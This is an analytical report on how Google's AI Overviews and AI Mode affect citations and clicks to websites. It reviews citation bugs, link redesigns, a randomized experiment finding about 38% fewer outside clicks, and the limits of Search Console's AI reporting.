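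The bug doesn't explain most of the lost domains, because 41,336 had disappeared by 29 January and 37,870 were still missing after the fix. About half of the domains with one or two citations dropped out in January, compared with about 19% of those with three. A site with a single citation in 100,000 searches disappears from the data as soon as Google swaps one link, so its absence doesn't mean that readers can no longer find it. By February Google was also citing 46,182 domains that hadn't appeared before, more than it had dropped.

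The biggest sites still gained share. SE Ranking measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the square of each domain's share of citations, so a few large shares raise it much more than many small ones. The index rose from 1.0 in early January to 1.44 in February, apparently on a scale of 100. YouTube's 10.74% share accounts for about 1.15 of the February figure. Google owns YouTube, so more than a tenth of these citations led to another Google service.

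Deda also writes that concentration increased in 15 of the 20 subjects. But her February figures for each subject are identical to Khromova's from 29 January, so they probably come from the period of the bug.

The share of AI Overview citations going to 33 large media outlets fell from 2.17% in early January to 2.03% in February. These outlets probably still gained links overall, because each AI Overview now cited more pages, though each link also had more competition beside it. SE Ranking's averages imply that the outlets had roughly 15,200 citations before the change and 18,200 after it.

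SE Ranking counted only sources in the side panel, so an AI Overview "without sources" could still have had links in its text. Some sources in the panel are also hard to see. If the panel showed only three sources before a click, as in the desktop example from Chapekis and colleagues, readers would at first see about a fifth of the average number of sources in February.

The study's figures may also be out of date. Southern (2026), in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*, reported in November that Google was also using this newer model for the hardest AI Overview questions. The average number of sources rose by almost a third after the previous model change, so the new model could have changed it again.

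### Missing links in AI Mode

People who type a follow-up question in the overlay end up in AI Mode, which had its own link problems.

In April, Lily Ray noticed that AI Mode was changing the titles of its citations, so a link might show only a person's name. The link was still there, but readers couldn't tell where it led. Patel confirmed that this was also a bug, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Fix AI Mode Bug Where It Changes Title Links* (2026).

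The number of distinct pages AI Mode cited also fell by 59% between late April and early June, according to Robinson (2026), in *Google Slashes Number of Unique URLs Cited in AI Mode, Gemini*. Robinson works for Evertune, which sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers. Google's Gemini chatbot cited 33% fewer distinct pages, even though its total citations rose. If AI Mode followed the same pattern, readers saw as many links as before, but more of them led to the same pages.

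The clearest failure came after 2 September, when Google let subscribers to two paid plans choose a model called Gemini 3.8 Flash in AI Mode. On 3 September, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Gemini 3.8 Flash Not Link / Citation Friendly?* (2026) showed Ghotra's examples of broad, early-stage searches that produced answers with no links or citations. Glenn Gabe, another SEO consultant, posted the new model's answer beside the default model's and asked what was going on. Stein replied on 4 September, "This isn't working as intended, and we'll roll out a fix soon."

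The issue seems to have been fixed, though the evidence is thin. According to WireBoard's *AI Mode Clouds the Search Forecast*, an AI-generated news summary, Search Engine Roundtable later found it apparently resolved.

This fault probably affected far fewer people than the one in February. Fernandez (2026), in *AI Mode on Gemini 3.8 Flash is showing fewer citations*, points out that people without a subscription couldn't choose the model. He also notes that nobody had published a citation rate for either model, so the screenshots can't show how often links went missing. But they do show that Google broke a promise. When it brought Gemini 3 to AI Mode in November 2025, Google wrote that "all responses have prominent links to high-quality content across the web."

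### What Google changed about its links

In 2025, Stein had called showing more links within AI answers Google's "north star," according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Mode Link Update, Click Share Data & ChatGPT Fan-Outs*. Google made several changes toward that goal in 2026.

On 17 February Google began rolling out pop-up cards on computers. When a reader moves the mouse over a group of links in an AI Overview or AI Mode, a card shows each site's name, icon and a short description. Schwartz welcomed the cards, writing in Search Engine Roundtable that they should make people more likely to visit sites than the older version did. Phone users didn't get the cards, but Google promised them more descriptive and prominent link icons, which should make citations easier to notice in the overlay.

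Google announced five more changes on 6 May, which Budaraju (2026), in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, described:

- suggested articles at the end of many answers
- labels on links to publications that the reader subscribes to
- previews of forum and social media posts, with the name of the writer or community
- more links right beside the text they relate to
- on computers, a preview of a website when the mouse is over its link

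The links beside the text are probably the most useful of these for checking a claim, because they show which source goes with which sentence. They also reduce the need for the old carousel. The suggested articles come closest to replacing the organic results that the overlay covers, since they can lead to pages the answer didn't cite. But Google picks them to go with its answer, so a site that ranks well in the organic results may still not appear.

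The other three have narrower uses. Subscription labels help only publishers that have subscribers and connect their subscriptions to Google. The website previews don't work on phones. Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More AI Search Links, Still No Click Data For SEOs* noted that previews of forum posts could reduce visits to the forums, because a reader who gets the useful sentence in the preview may not open the thread. Schwartz was more positive, writing in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Improves Links Within AI Mode & AI Overviews In 5 Ways* (2026) that he was glad to see the changes, some of which he had already liked in tests.

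Two smaller changes followed. From 27 May, people could spot links from websites they had chosen as favourites, according to Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*. In October Google said links within the text would appear "higher up in responses more frequently" (Li, 2026, *Google AI Mode and AI Overview updates work to elevate links*). It also added pictures to the links at the end of some answers. Moving links higher should help phone users in particular, because little of an answer fits on their screens.

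Making links look better would not have helped during the February or September faults, because the affected answers had no links.

In June, Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* still used the word "prominent" without defining it. A fair test would count the links that a phone user can see in the overlay before tapping or scrolling further, but no such count seems to exist. AI Overviews mostly did have sources, as Google had promised, once it fixed the February bug, at least on computers.

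Google covered the organic results on purpose, whereas the citations missing from AI Mode were an accident. DesignRush, a directory of marketing agencies that also publishes industry news, drew this distinction in September when it compared the missing citations with the AI Overviews that expand automatically. Google promised to fix the missing citations but defended the expanding Overviews, which pushed results down the page, as useful to searchers. It had defended the overlay in much the same way in January, and none of the link changes uncovered the results.

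## Does sending searchers into AI answers reduce clicks to websites?

AI Overviews reduce clicks. In the best test so far, people clicked to outside websites about 38% less often on searches where they saw one. People whose searches all went to AI Mode also clicked less than usual, though that result is much less certain. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how the overlay, which falls somewhere between the two, affects clicks.

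### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

Comparing searches that had an AI Overview with searches that didn't can mislead, because Google favours showing one for questions that a summary can answer. People might click less after those questions even without an AI Overview.

Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoided this problem in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* by randomly choosing who saw the summaries. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for money, and had them install a Chrome extension on a desktop computer. The extension recorded searches and clicks, and it could change Google's results page as the page loaded. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey, 1,065 ended up in the study, according to PPC Land.

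Each person took part for two weeks between 7 January and 10 February 2026, in one of three groups:

- 396 people saw Google as usual, with AI Overviews whenever Google chose to show them.
- 374 people saw Google without AI Overviews. The extension removed each one and moved the other results up to fill the gap.
- 295 people went to AI Mode whenever they searched.

The extension noted when it had removed an AI Overview, so the researchers could compare the same sort of search with and without one.

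| | AI Overviews shown | AI Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an AI Overview** | | |
| Outside clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| **Searches that didn't** | | |
| Outside clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Zero-click searches | 50% | 47% |

A rate of 0.38 means 38 clicks for every 100 searches. The lower half of the table covers searches where the extension changed nothing, as a check on the method. Both groups should have behaved alike on those searches, and the differences between them are small enough to be due to chance.

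People clicked on about 0.02 ads per search whether or not they saw the summary. The researchers recorded too few ad clicks to detect a small change, but the drop they did detect was in clicks on unpaid links.

More than 95% of people in these two groups said afterwards that they hadn't noticed any change to Google or weren't sure, so it's unlikely that they clicked differently to please the researchers. Sen told the podcast host Eric Seufert, in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that about 60% of participants kept the extension after they were paid. The researchers then swapped the two groups, hiding AI Overviews from the people who had been seeing them and restoring them for the others. Clicks again rose when the summaries disappeared.

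A revision in June barely changed the figures. It put the loss at 39.8%, from 0.62 clicks per search to 0.37.

The study is limited by its participants, who were all fairly active internet users in the United States willing to install tracking software. The study period also included the launch of Gemini 3 and the bug that left some AI Overviews without sources. The bug probably made little difference, because people seldom used those links. Agarwal and Sen reported in an article for the policy site ProMarket that citations inside AI Overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks.

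### Which clicks disappeared

The loss of clicks came almost entirely from AI Overviews at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. On those searches, people averaged 0.32 clicks to outside websites per search with the AI Overview and 0.60 without it. When the AI Overview appeared further down, the averages were 0.68 with it and 0.69 without it.

Google might be able to give publishers their clicks back by moving the summary down, but the experiment didn't test this. Google chose the positions, and it may put a summary lower on searches where people already intend to visit a website. Agarwal suggested to Seufert that Google could also shorten the visible part to a line or two, or ask people whether they wanted a summary. He didn't expect Google to do either without pressure from regulators.

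Sites at the top of the organic results lost the most clicks. The first organic result got 0.12 clicks per search when an AI Overview appeared above it, about half the 0.23 it got without one. Lower results lost fewer clicks because they got fewer to begin with. The gardening site in the lawn example would therefore gain fewer clicks by climbing from fourth place to first than it would have before.

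The June revision also sorted searches by purpose. PPC Land reports that hiding the summary had a clear effect when people wanted information, adding 0.26 clicks per search. These searches made up 71% of the total. The researchers couldn't distinguish the effect from zero for searches aimed at reaching a particular site or buying something, but they had far fewer of these.

AI Overviews reduced clicks more among people who were comfortable using AI tools. Hiding the summaries added about 0.28 clicks per search for them and 0.15 for everyone else. People comfortable with AI tools are probably also the most likely to type a follow-up question in the overlay, which would further reduce their visits to websites.

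### From one search to a thousand

The 38% figure applies only to searches with an AI Overview. The loss across all searches also depends on how often Google shows AI Overviews, which was about 42% of the time in the experiment.

Of 1,000 searches, 420 would have an AI Overview. At 0.38 clicks each, those would produce about 160 clicks. The other 580, at 0.63 clicks each, would produce about 365, for a total of 525. Without AI Overviews, the 420 searches would produce 256 clicks at 0.61 each, bringing the total to about 622. Websites therefore lose about 97 clicks, or roughly 16%.

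The answer depends heavily on the share of searches with a summary:

| Share of searches with an AI Overview | Clicks with AI Overviews | Clicks without | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.7%, as Xu and colleagues found for trending searches | 596 | 627 | 5% |
| 42%, as in the experiment | 525 | 622 | 16% |
| 48%, Semrush's figure for July 2026 | 510 | 620 | 18% |

These calculations assume that each AI Overview prevents the same number of clicks wherever it appears. That is doubtful for trending searches, many of which are about news, and for the searches that Google has added since January.

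Total clicks per person provide another check on the 16%. Over the two weeks, people who saw Google as usual made an average of 51 outside clicks, about 16 of them on searches with an AI Overview. People who didn't see the summaries made 7.6 more clicks on that type of search, which implies a loss of about 13% (7.6 of 58.6 clicks). Comparing the two groups' average click rates, 0.52 and 0.64, gives 19%, but part of that gap comes from searches that never had a summary. The experiment therefore suggests a loss of between 13% and 19%.

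A 16% loss across all searches is an average, and few sites will match it. A shop that people look up by name might lose almost nothing. A site that mostly answers questions and usually ranks first could lose nearly half its Google visits.

### Were people happier with the summaries?

Agarwal and Sen asked participants at the end of the study how satisfied they were with Google Search, how good the information was and how easy it was to find. Average ratings were around 4 out of 5 on all three questions, and nearly the same whether or not people had seen AI Overviews. These ratings don't suggest that AI Overviews saved people the kind of trouble that might justify fewer clicks.

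This is good evidence that people don't miss the summaries much, but it doesn't show that the summaries are useless. The survey asked people to look back over two weeks, and Agarwal acknowledged to Seufert that someone might have saved a few seconds on a search and forgotten by then. He thinks people read whatever is at the top of the page, whether a summary or a link, and are content with either.

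The survey could pick up bigger differences, and the AI Mode group's answers showed large ones on its five-point scale. According to PPC Land, that group rated its overall satisfaction 1.14 points lower than people using Google as usual, the quality of information 1.15 points lower and the ease of finding it 0.87 points lower.

### What happened in AI Mode

People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 outside clicks per search, and 70% of their searches were zero-click. For people using Google as usual, the figures were 0.52 and 60%. Both groups' figures cover every search, including those that wouldn't have had an AI Overview, so they aren't comparable with the 0.38 and 72% above.

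Agarwal and Sen counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search. If somebody asked about the weedy lawn, then about dogs, then about the best month to spray, any clicks counted towards that one search. On the ordinary results page, those questions would have been three searches, each with its own chance of a click. Counting this way makes AI Mode's click rate look higher, but it was still 31% lower.

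But many people left the group early. Some uninstalled the extension. The researchers also counted people as leaving if they installed a different extension that added a code to their searches to make Google show plain web links. Dropout was much lower in the other two groups, where people had little reason to notice the extension.

Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, but they can become different if one type of person is more likely to leave. Imagine 100 people, half of whom click 0.7 times per search and half 0.3 times, for an average of 0.5. Suppose AI Mode changes nobody's clicking, but 25 of the frequent clickers dislike it and leave. The average among the remaining 75 falls to 0.43, a 13% drop caused entirely by those departures.

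Something like this probably happened in the experiment, since people who force Google to show web links presumably like clicking on them. The researchers therefore call the AI Mode results exploratory, and the true effect could be smaller than 31%. The satisfaction scores may instead understate how much people disliked AI Mode, because those who disliked it most had probably left before the survey.

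Another reason not to apply these figures to the overlay is that the extension sent people to AI Mode for everything, even if they only wanted to reach their bank's website. People who reach AI Mode from the overlay have chosen to ask a follow-up question, and they may already be less interested in visiting a website.

### A smaller loss at Wikipedia

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares search traffic to the same Wikipedia articles in English, German and French. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but didn't bring them to Germany or France that year. Americans make up about 40% of the readers of English Wikipedia, while most readers of the German and French editions are in Europe. If the summaries reduce visits, search traffic to an English article should fall more than traffic to the same article in German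 or French.

AI Overviews modestly reduced search visits. Across 499,927 articles that exist in both English and German, average monthly search visits to the English versions fell about 16%, from 4,222 before the launch to 3,559 afterwards. Visits to the German versions also fell about 11%, without AI Overviews. After adjusting for that decline, the loss for English was 5.45%. A comparison with French, using 530,873 articles, gives a loss of 4.82%. The researchers estimate the total loss at around 100 million visits a month.

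This figure is much lower than 38%, but it covers all search visits to English Wikipedia, including those from countries without AI Overviews, from other search engines and from searches where no summary appeared. If the whole loss had come from American readers, their search visits would have fallen by about 13%, which isn't far from the experiment's 16%. The 13% is a rough upper estimate, because Google also launched AI Overviews in the United Kingdom, India and four other countries in August 2024, and readers there probably account for some of the loss.

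The method depends on English and German traffic otherwise changing in the same way. A comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period gives a loss of 16.5%, so the choice of comparison language affects the estimate quite a lot. Xu and colleagues cite about 15% for this study, apparently from an earlier version. The October 2026 version is the one to use, and its estimates from the German and French comparisons are close to each other.

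### What a browsing panel recorded

Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Their sample represented the population better than the experiment's did, because the panel recruited people by home address rather than through a website for paid studies. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They also ended their browsing session more often after seeing a page with a summary (26% of the time) than after one without (16%).

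The panel study was observational, so its numbers combine the effect of the summary with the effect of the kind of question that triggers one. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the length and wording of searches, but such adjustments can't fully account for how much reading a question requires, which can vary greatly between questions of the same length.

A less obvious weakness is that the researchers didn't record the results pages as people saw them. They reran the searches on 10 and 11 April and checked which ones produced an AI Overview then. Some pages they counted as having a summary may not have had one in March, and vice versa. Such mistakes would usually make the two groups look more alike than they were. PPC Land reported that Google objected to the study for other reasons, saying it used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

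Only 1% of visits to a page with an AI Overview led to a click on a source cited in it. This figure can't be compared directly with the experiment's 8%, because it is a share of visits rather than clicks. About one in nine of the panel's clicks from pages with a summary, or roughly 11%, went to a citation. The two results are therefore broadly similar, with citations bringing in a small part of the traffic.

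### Has the decline stopped?

Agencies that manage websites for clients have reported steeper falls than any of the academic studies. But one of them, Seer Interactive, also reported signs in *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) that click-through rates were stabilizing in January and February 2026 after a long decline. It cautioned against forecasting a recovery from those two months alone.

A click-through rate can stop falling without recovering. In Seer's previous study, which covered 42 client organisations, the rate for organic results on searches with AI Overviews fell 61% between June 2024 and September 2025. If the rate then holds steady, those sites still get only about 39% as many clicks from each appearance as they did in June 2024.

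AI Overviews also can't explain all of the 61% drop. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that the organic click-through rate for searches without them fell 41% over a year, and notes that the cause is unclear. If the two figures cover roughly the same period, the rate for searches with AI Overviews fell about 34% relative to other searches. That is close to the experiment's 38%, though the match may be partly luck.

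Click-through rates can also mislead by falling when a site has lost no clicks. Seer Interactive was alarmed to see the rate fall from March 2025 for brands that AI Overviews cited, but then found that their clicks had stayed flat while they appeared in more than twice as many searches. For example, a site that gets 40 clicks from 1,000 appearances has a rate of 4%. If it gets the same 40 clicks from 2,100 appearances, the rate drops to 1.9%.

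### Google's claim that total clicks are stable

Liz Reid, Google's head of search, wrote in August 2025 that click volumes were "relatively stable". She said outside studies "inaccurately suggest dramatic declines in aggregate traffic", as Digiday reported.

Reid's claim and the experiment's results can both be true, because total clicks can hold steady while clicks per search fall if people search more. In the example of 1,000 searches, people would need to make about 18% more searches to bring the 525 clicks back to 622. Agarwal and Sen found no sign of such an increase. People who saw AI Overviews made about 98 searches in two weeks and people who didn't made about 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But a two-week study of people who already use Google can't show whether AI features bring in new users or keep existing ones from leaving for ChatGPT.

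Some evidence suggests that people leave ordinary search engines for AI chatbots. A study by Nicolas Padilla and three colleagues, described in UCLA Anderson Review, tracked Americans' browsing in 2022 and 2023. About 20 weeks after people started using an AI chatbot regularly, their use of ordinary search engines began to decline, eventually falling by 21.7%. Some of the visits that publishers have lost since then may therefore have gone to chatbots. Business Insider's search traffic, for example, fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and AI Overviews were available to the American public for less than a year of that period.

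Even if total clicks are stable, a site whose share is shrinking still loses traffic. Digital Content Next, a trade body for large publishers, collected Google traffic figures from 19 of its members in May and June 2025. The median publisher's visits were down 10% on the year before, and twice as many publishers reported a fall as a rise, according to Xu and colleagues. Nineteen publishers are a small sample of the web. Google has data on all of it, but Reid's claim that clicks are "stable" is hard to test without the click counts.

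### Why Reddit gained

At least one large site, Reddit, seems to have benefited from AI Overviews. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) studied about 105,000 of its discussion communities. The comparison group was communities marked as unsafe for work, because Google bars sexually explicit communities from its AI answers but still lists them in the organic results. After AI Overviews spread beyond the United States in August 2024, daily comments in the other communities rose by 12% relative to the comparison group.

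The increase was largest where people share opinions and experiences. A summary can state which herbicide kills clover, but someone who wants to know how it worked for other gardeners may still open the thread. Reddit is unusual, though, because AI Overviews cite it very often. The study also counts comments, which most visitors to a website never write.

The closest available evidence on moving searchers from a summary to a conversation comes from Reddit, after Google made AI Mode available in most of the world in August 2025. Before the rollout, Reddit communities built around experiences had gained about 17 comments a day relative to similar excluded ones. By the end of the year, that gain had fallen to fewer than 5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people had less reason to visit Reddit because they could now get the extra detail by asking Google.

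The drop fits the critics' argument about follow-up questions very well, but AI Mode seems unlikely to have removed nearly three-quarters of the gain by itself within a few months. It was a small product in late 2025, and people had to seek it out. The researchers point out that the effect held steady until July and then dropped, which makes a slow change in people's habits less likely. Some other change at Google or Reddit that autumn could also explain the drop.

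### Are the remaining clicks worth more?

Google also claims in its defence that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. Reid has said that these visitors are more ready to buy, according to PPC Land.

The experiment suggests that the visits AI Overviews prevented were about as good as those that still happened. If the summaries mainly prevented pointless visits, hiding them should bring those visits back and make the average visit worse. Agarwal and Sen found no noticeable difference between people who saw AI Overviews and people who didn't in how often they pressed the back button to return to Google, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, or how long they stayed.

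Google could still be right about sales, because the researchers couldn't see whether anyone bought something or subscribed after reaching a website. Sen also suggested to Seufert that Google might be measuring something else, such as only clicks on links inside AI Overviews, which were too few in the experiment to study separately.

Even so, each remaining click would need to be worth about 60% more than before to make up for the fall from 0.61 clicks to 0.38.

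### What the overlay adds

None of these studies isolates the overlay's effect. The experiment ran only on desktop computers, and the Wikipedia, browsing-panel and Reddit figures all end before the launch. Seer's figures run into February 2026, but they don't separate the overlay's effect from those of the new Gemini model and the bug.

The question for the overlay is also narrower. AI Overviews were already costing websites clicks on phones before January 2026. The overlay can only add to that loss when somebody taps "Show more", since everyone else sees the same page as before. Its extra cost for each AI Overview is therefore:

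*share of people who tap "Show more" × (their outside clicks in the old design − their outside clicks in the overlay)*

"Outside clicks" here means all clicks to websites that follow from the search, including clicks on citations in the overlay, links in AI Mode and organic results after the user closes the overlay.

Suppose that 30% of people tap the button, and that they used to make 0.30 outside clicks each but now make 0.24. The overlay then costs 0.3 × 0.06, or 0.018 clicks. That is 18 clicks for every 1,000 AI Overviews, compared with about 230 for showing the AI Overview in the first place, if phones resemble computers. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

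| Share who tap "Show more" | 0.03 fewer clicks each | 0.06 fewer | 0.15 fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| 30% | 9 | 18 | 45 |
| 88% | 26 | 53 | 132 |

*Clicks lost per 1,000 AI Overviews on phones.*

The only published figure for the share of people who tap is 88%, from the May 2025 study of 70 people, and it is probably close to an upper limit. There seems to be no figure for the change in clicks, so it is impossible to tell which part of the table is right.

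In the experiment, people made 0.38 outside clicks per search with an AI Overview and 0.36 per search in AI Mode. The small difference is weak evidence that the overlay barely reduces clicks, because the 0.38 includes people who never expanded the summary and the 0.36 includes searches for particular websites, where people click a lot. Most people who open the overlay may also never reach AI Mode.

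The experiment suggests that people mostly use whatever is in front of them, so the overlay probably prevents more website visits than its follow-up questions create. The size of the net loss is harder to guess.

Google should have a record of what people tapped in its own tests. Outsiders would have to run an experiment like Agarwal and Sen's, but on phones instead of computers, giving people the old or new button at random and counting their visits to websites.

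## What can a website owner see in their own figures?

When the overlay launched in January 2026, website owners could see how many clicks they got from Google, but not how many came from AI Overviews or AI Mode. Since 1 December 2026 Google has shown them clicks from the two products combined. It still doesn't show which visits came through the overlay.

### What Search Console showed in January 2026

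Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners, reports clicks, impressions, click-through rate and average position. An impression is roughly one appearance of a link to the site. By January, the totals included both AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google had added AI Mode to them in June 2025 with no way to separate it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Now Counting AI Mode Clicks, Impressions & Positions* (2025). Glenn Gabe complained at the time that ordinary links, AI Overviews and AI Mode were "all grouped together".

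Owners could also look up the searches that brought people to their sites, but only the 1,000 most common. Google leaves out rare searches to protect privacy, according to its *Performance report (Search results)*. Follow-up questions are often long and specific, so many were probably left out.

Google's *What are impressions, position, and clicks?* sets out the counting rules. Google counts a click when someone follows a link to a page outside Google. An organic result gets an impression as soon as the results page containing it loads, even if nobody scrolls down to it. A link in an AI Overview gets an impression only when it comes into view, which may take a scroll or a tap. Google treats a follow-up question in AI Mode as a new search, so the links in the new answer get new impressions.

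The help page doesn't mention the overlay. Applied to the weedy lawn search on a phone, its rules would work roughly like this:

| What the person does | What Google counts for the gardening site |
|---|---|
| Loads the results page, where the site is an organic result | One impression, even if the person never scrolls to it |
| Taps "Show more" | No click, but an impression for a citation that comes into view |
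| Taps that citation | One click |
| Asks "Is it safe for dogs?" | No click, but a new impression if AI Mode shows a link to the site |
| Closes the overlay and taps the organic result | One click |

The critics predicted that people who opened the overlay would visit fewer websites. Owners could not use Search Console to test this, because it didn't show how many people tapped "Show more" or what they did next. If the critics were right, a site's organic result would have kept its impressions and lost clicks, but a better page from a competitor could have had the same effect.

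Checking by hand didn't help much either. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Link Placement Makes Search Console Tracking Tricky* (2025) noted that the same search could show different citation cards a minute later.

### Impressions without clicks

On 3 June 2026 Google announced separate reports for its AI features. Site owners could see impressions by page, country, device and date, according to Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026). Only some sites got the reports at first, but they were widely available by the time Practical Ecommerce published *Search Console's New AI Data Is a Start*.

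Carolyn Shelby, an SEO consultant, noted that Google's new figures show impressions but not clicks. In Search Engine Journal's *Google Now Reports AI Search Impressions. Here's How To Read Them*, she listed other missing data, including the searches themselves and where in the answer Google had placed each link.

John Mueller, who answers site owners' questions for Google, said that if people have to open something to see a link, the link counts as an impression only when they open it. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Mueller Explains How AI Search Impressions Get Counted* suggested that this was why owners might find their pages in more AI answers than the report recorded. On 1 July Mueller gave the same answer about links behind "Show more", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: When AI Performance Reports Count Impressions* (2026).

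The phone figures in the new report included citations that people saw in the overlay, citations that were visible without a tap, and everything in AI Mode. Practical Ecommerce noted that owners could not filter the impressions by feature.

Google was making claims about clicks that owners couldn't check. *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* (Southern, 2026) made this point in July about Google's figure of billions of clicks a week. Publishers had only impressions to cite. In November the large publisher Ziff Davis said its organic visits from Google had fallen about 37% and referred to its AI report (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). Impressions can show that Google was using the company's pages in AI answers, but not that those answers caused the fall.

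### Clicks from 1 December

Google began adding clicks and click-through rates to the AI reports on 1 December. It defines a click in these reports as a visit to the site from an AI feature in Google Search (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*).

Google is also adding "query groups", which sort searches into topics. It won't show individual searches because so many are unique that showing them could compromise people's privacy. The groups and a figure for each site's share of AI impressions were not yet available at launch, according to Southern (2026), in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*.

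Owners can now work out how many clicks came from outside the AI features by subtracting the AI figures from the main web totals. Those totals include the AI figures, according to Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)*. This method is less reliable for impressions. Google counts only one impression when it both cites a page and lists it as an organic result for the same search, according to TechWyse's *Google's John Mueller Clarifies How Impressions Are Counted*.

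Website owners still can't pick out the overlay in these figures. Google's help page for the AI report lists no way to separate AI Overviews from AI Mode, and the accounts of the December launch don't mention one. Owners therefore can't tell a tap on a citation in the overlay from one in the shortened summary, or a click after a follow-up question from one by somebody who opened AI Mode directly. The closest figure they have is the number of AI clicks from phones, which combines all four.

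### Do half of sites really do better in AI features?

When Google announced the new figures, it said that 50% of sites that get impressions in its AI features every day have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Schwartz wrote that he chuckles at statements like this.

The claim may well be true, but it's weaker than it sounds. It leaves out sites that Google cites only now and then, and it gives a small blog as much weight as a national newspaper. It also implies that about half the sites do no better in AI features.

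Google's counting rules also favor AI features in this comparison. Suppose the gardening site is the last organic result for one question, and Google cites it behind "Show more" for another. People search for each question 1,000 times. For the first, 300 people scroll far enough to see the link, and for the second, 300 tap the button and see the citation. Three people click in each case. Google counts 1,000 impressions for the organic result and 300 for the citation, so the click-through rates are 0.3% and 1%, even though the same number of people saw and clicked each link.

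The click-through rate for "Search overall" combines the two kinds of impression, which Shelby had months earlier warned owners not to do.

Steven Wilson-Beales, who writes a newsletter for publishers, checked the claim against sites whose figures he could see. He reports in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* (2026) that it wasn't true of most of them. AI features brought a "noticeable minority" of web clicks on the typical site. Between the two periods he compared, AI impressions rose on every site, but the click-through rate fell on most.

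He says that his sites aren't a fair sample of the web and that Google may not be wrong. If the 50% figure were exactly right and he had picked ten sites at random, there would still be about a 38% chance that most of them had a lower rate in AI features. Clicks may not have fallen even though the rates did, because impressions were rising, as they were for the cited brands in Seer Interactive's data.

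Wilson-Beales also says the AI figures could look too good. An AI Overview can contain a Top Stories box, a row of news headlines that Google also shows elsewhere in its results. Google doesn't explain in its help pages whether clicks on those headlines count as AI clicks. If they do, a news site's good rate might come from clicks on its headlines rather than on its citations.

Other early checks also gave mixed results. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, looked at about ten sites with a combined 165 million AI impressions and roughly 250,000 clicks, a click-through rate of 0.15%. One site had 92.8% of those impressions, and without it the rate is about 0.7%. Individual sites ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%. In his polls, somewhat more people reported a lower click-through rate in AI features than reported a higher one.

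Search Engine Journal's *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (2026) also covered ten sites and found their combined click-through rate in AI features was less than half their rate in web search. This is compatible with Google's claim, because a few large sites with low rates can pull down the combined figure even when half of the sites do better in AI features.

### A better rate and fewer visits

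Even a site that does well on Google's measure can be losing readers. Here is an invented year for the gardening site:

| Per month | Before | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| AI impressions | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Clicks from AI features | 200 | 450 |
| Click-through rate in AI features | 1% | 1.5% |
| Clicks from the rest of Search | 3,800 | 3,000 |
| **All clicks from Google Search** | **4,000** | **3,450** |

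The site's visits are down nearly 14% because it has lost 800 clicks from the rest of Search and gained only 250 from AI features. Yet in the AI report, clicks have more than doubled and the rate is up by half.

The overall click-through rate can rise too. If people ask AI Mode a follow-up question instead of running another search, the site may stop appearing in some searches where few people clicked on it. If its total impressions fell from 100,000 to 80,000 and its clicks fell from 4,000 to 3,450, its overall rate would rise from 4% to 4.3%.

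An owner with both reports would at least notice the lost visits. They couldn't tell how many of the 800 clicks were lost because of AI answers, since Search Console doesn't record visits that never happened. Measuring that requires a comparison with people who didn't see the answers, as in Agarwal and Sen's experiment.

### The site that left for a month

Cyrus Shepard, who runs the SEO consultancy Zyppy, found a way to estimate clicks from Google's AI features before Google published them. In September 2026 he used Google's new opt-out setting to remove Zyppy's site from AI Overviews and AI Mode for 28 days, then put it back. Any difference in total clicks would suggest how many the AI features had been sending.

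Shepard (2026) reports in *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* that the site disappeared from AI answers within an hour of opting out. Before that, it got 500 to 1,000 AI impressions a day, about 10% of its total impressions. Shepard estimated that 0.9% of those AI impressions led to a click, with a reasonable range of 0.7% to 1.1%, compared with about 0.4% for the site overall. By that estimate, AI impressions brought in about 21% of the site's clicks.

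Meng Liu, a researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, has independent evidence that Zyppy left AI Overviews. For *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026), Liu used archived results pages on which Zyppy ranked in the top ten and Google showed an AI Overview. Google cited the site on six of ten such pages shortly before the setting opened to everyone, and on none of seven during the test. This confirms that the citations were missing but does not confirm the estimate of clicks.

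The estimate rests on very few clicks. At a click rate of 0.9%, the site's AI impressions produced about five to nine clicks a day. If the site got 30 clicks a day from Google in total, or 840 in 28 days, a 21% loss would be about 176 clicks. Chance alone could easily change the difference between two such months by 40 clicks in either direction, and sometimes by twice that. The loss is probably real, but the true share could plausibly be from 12% to 30%, even if nothing else changed between the two periods. Other things may well have changed, because many people come back from holiday in September and Google had started expanding some AI Overviews automatically in August.

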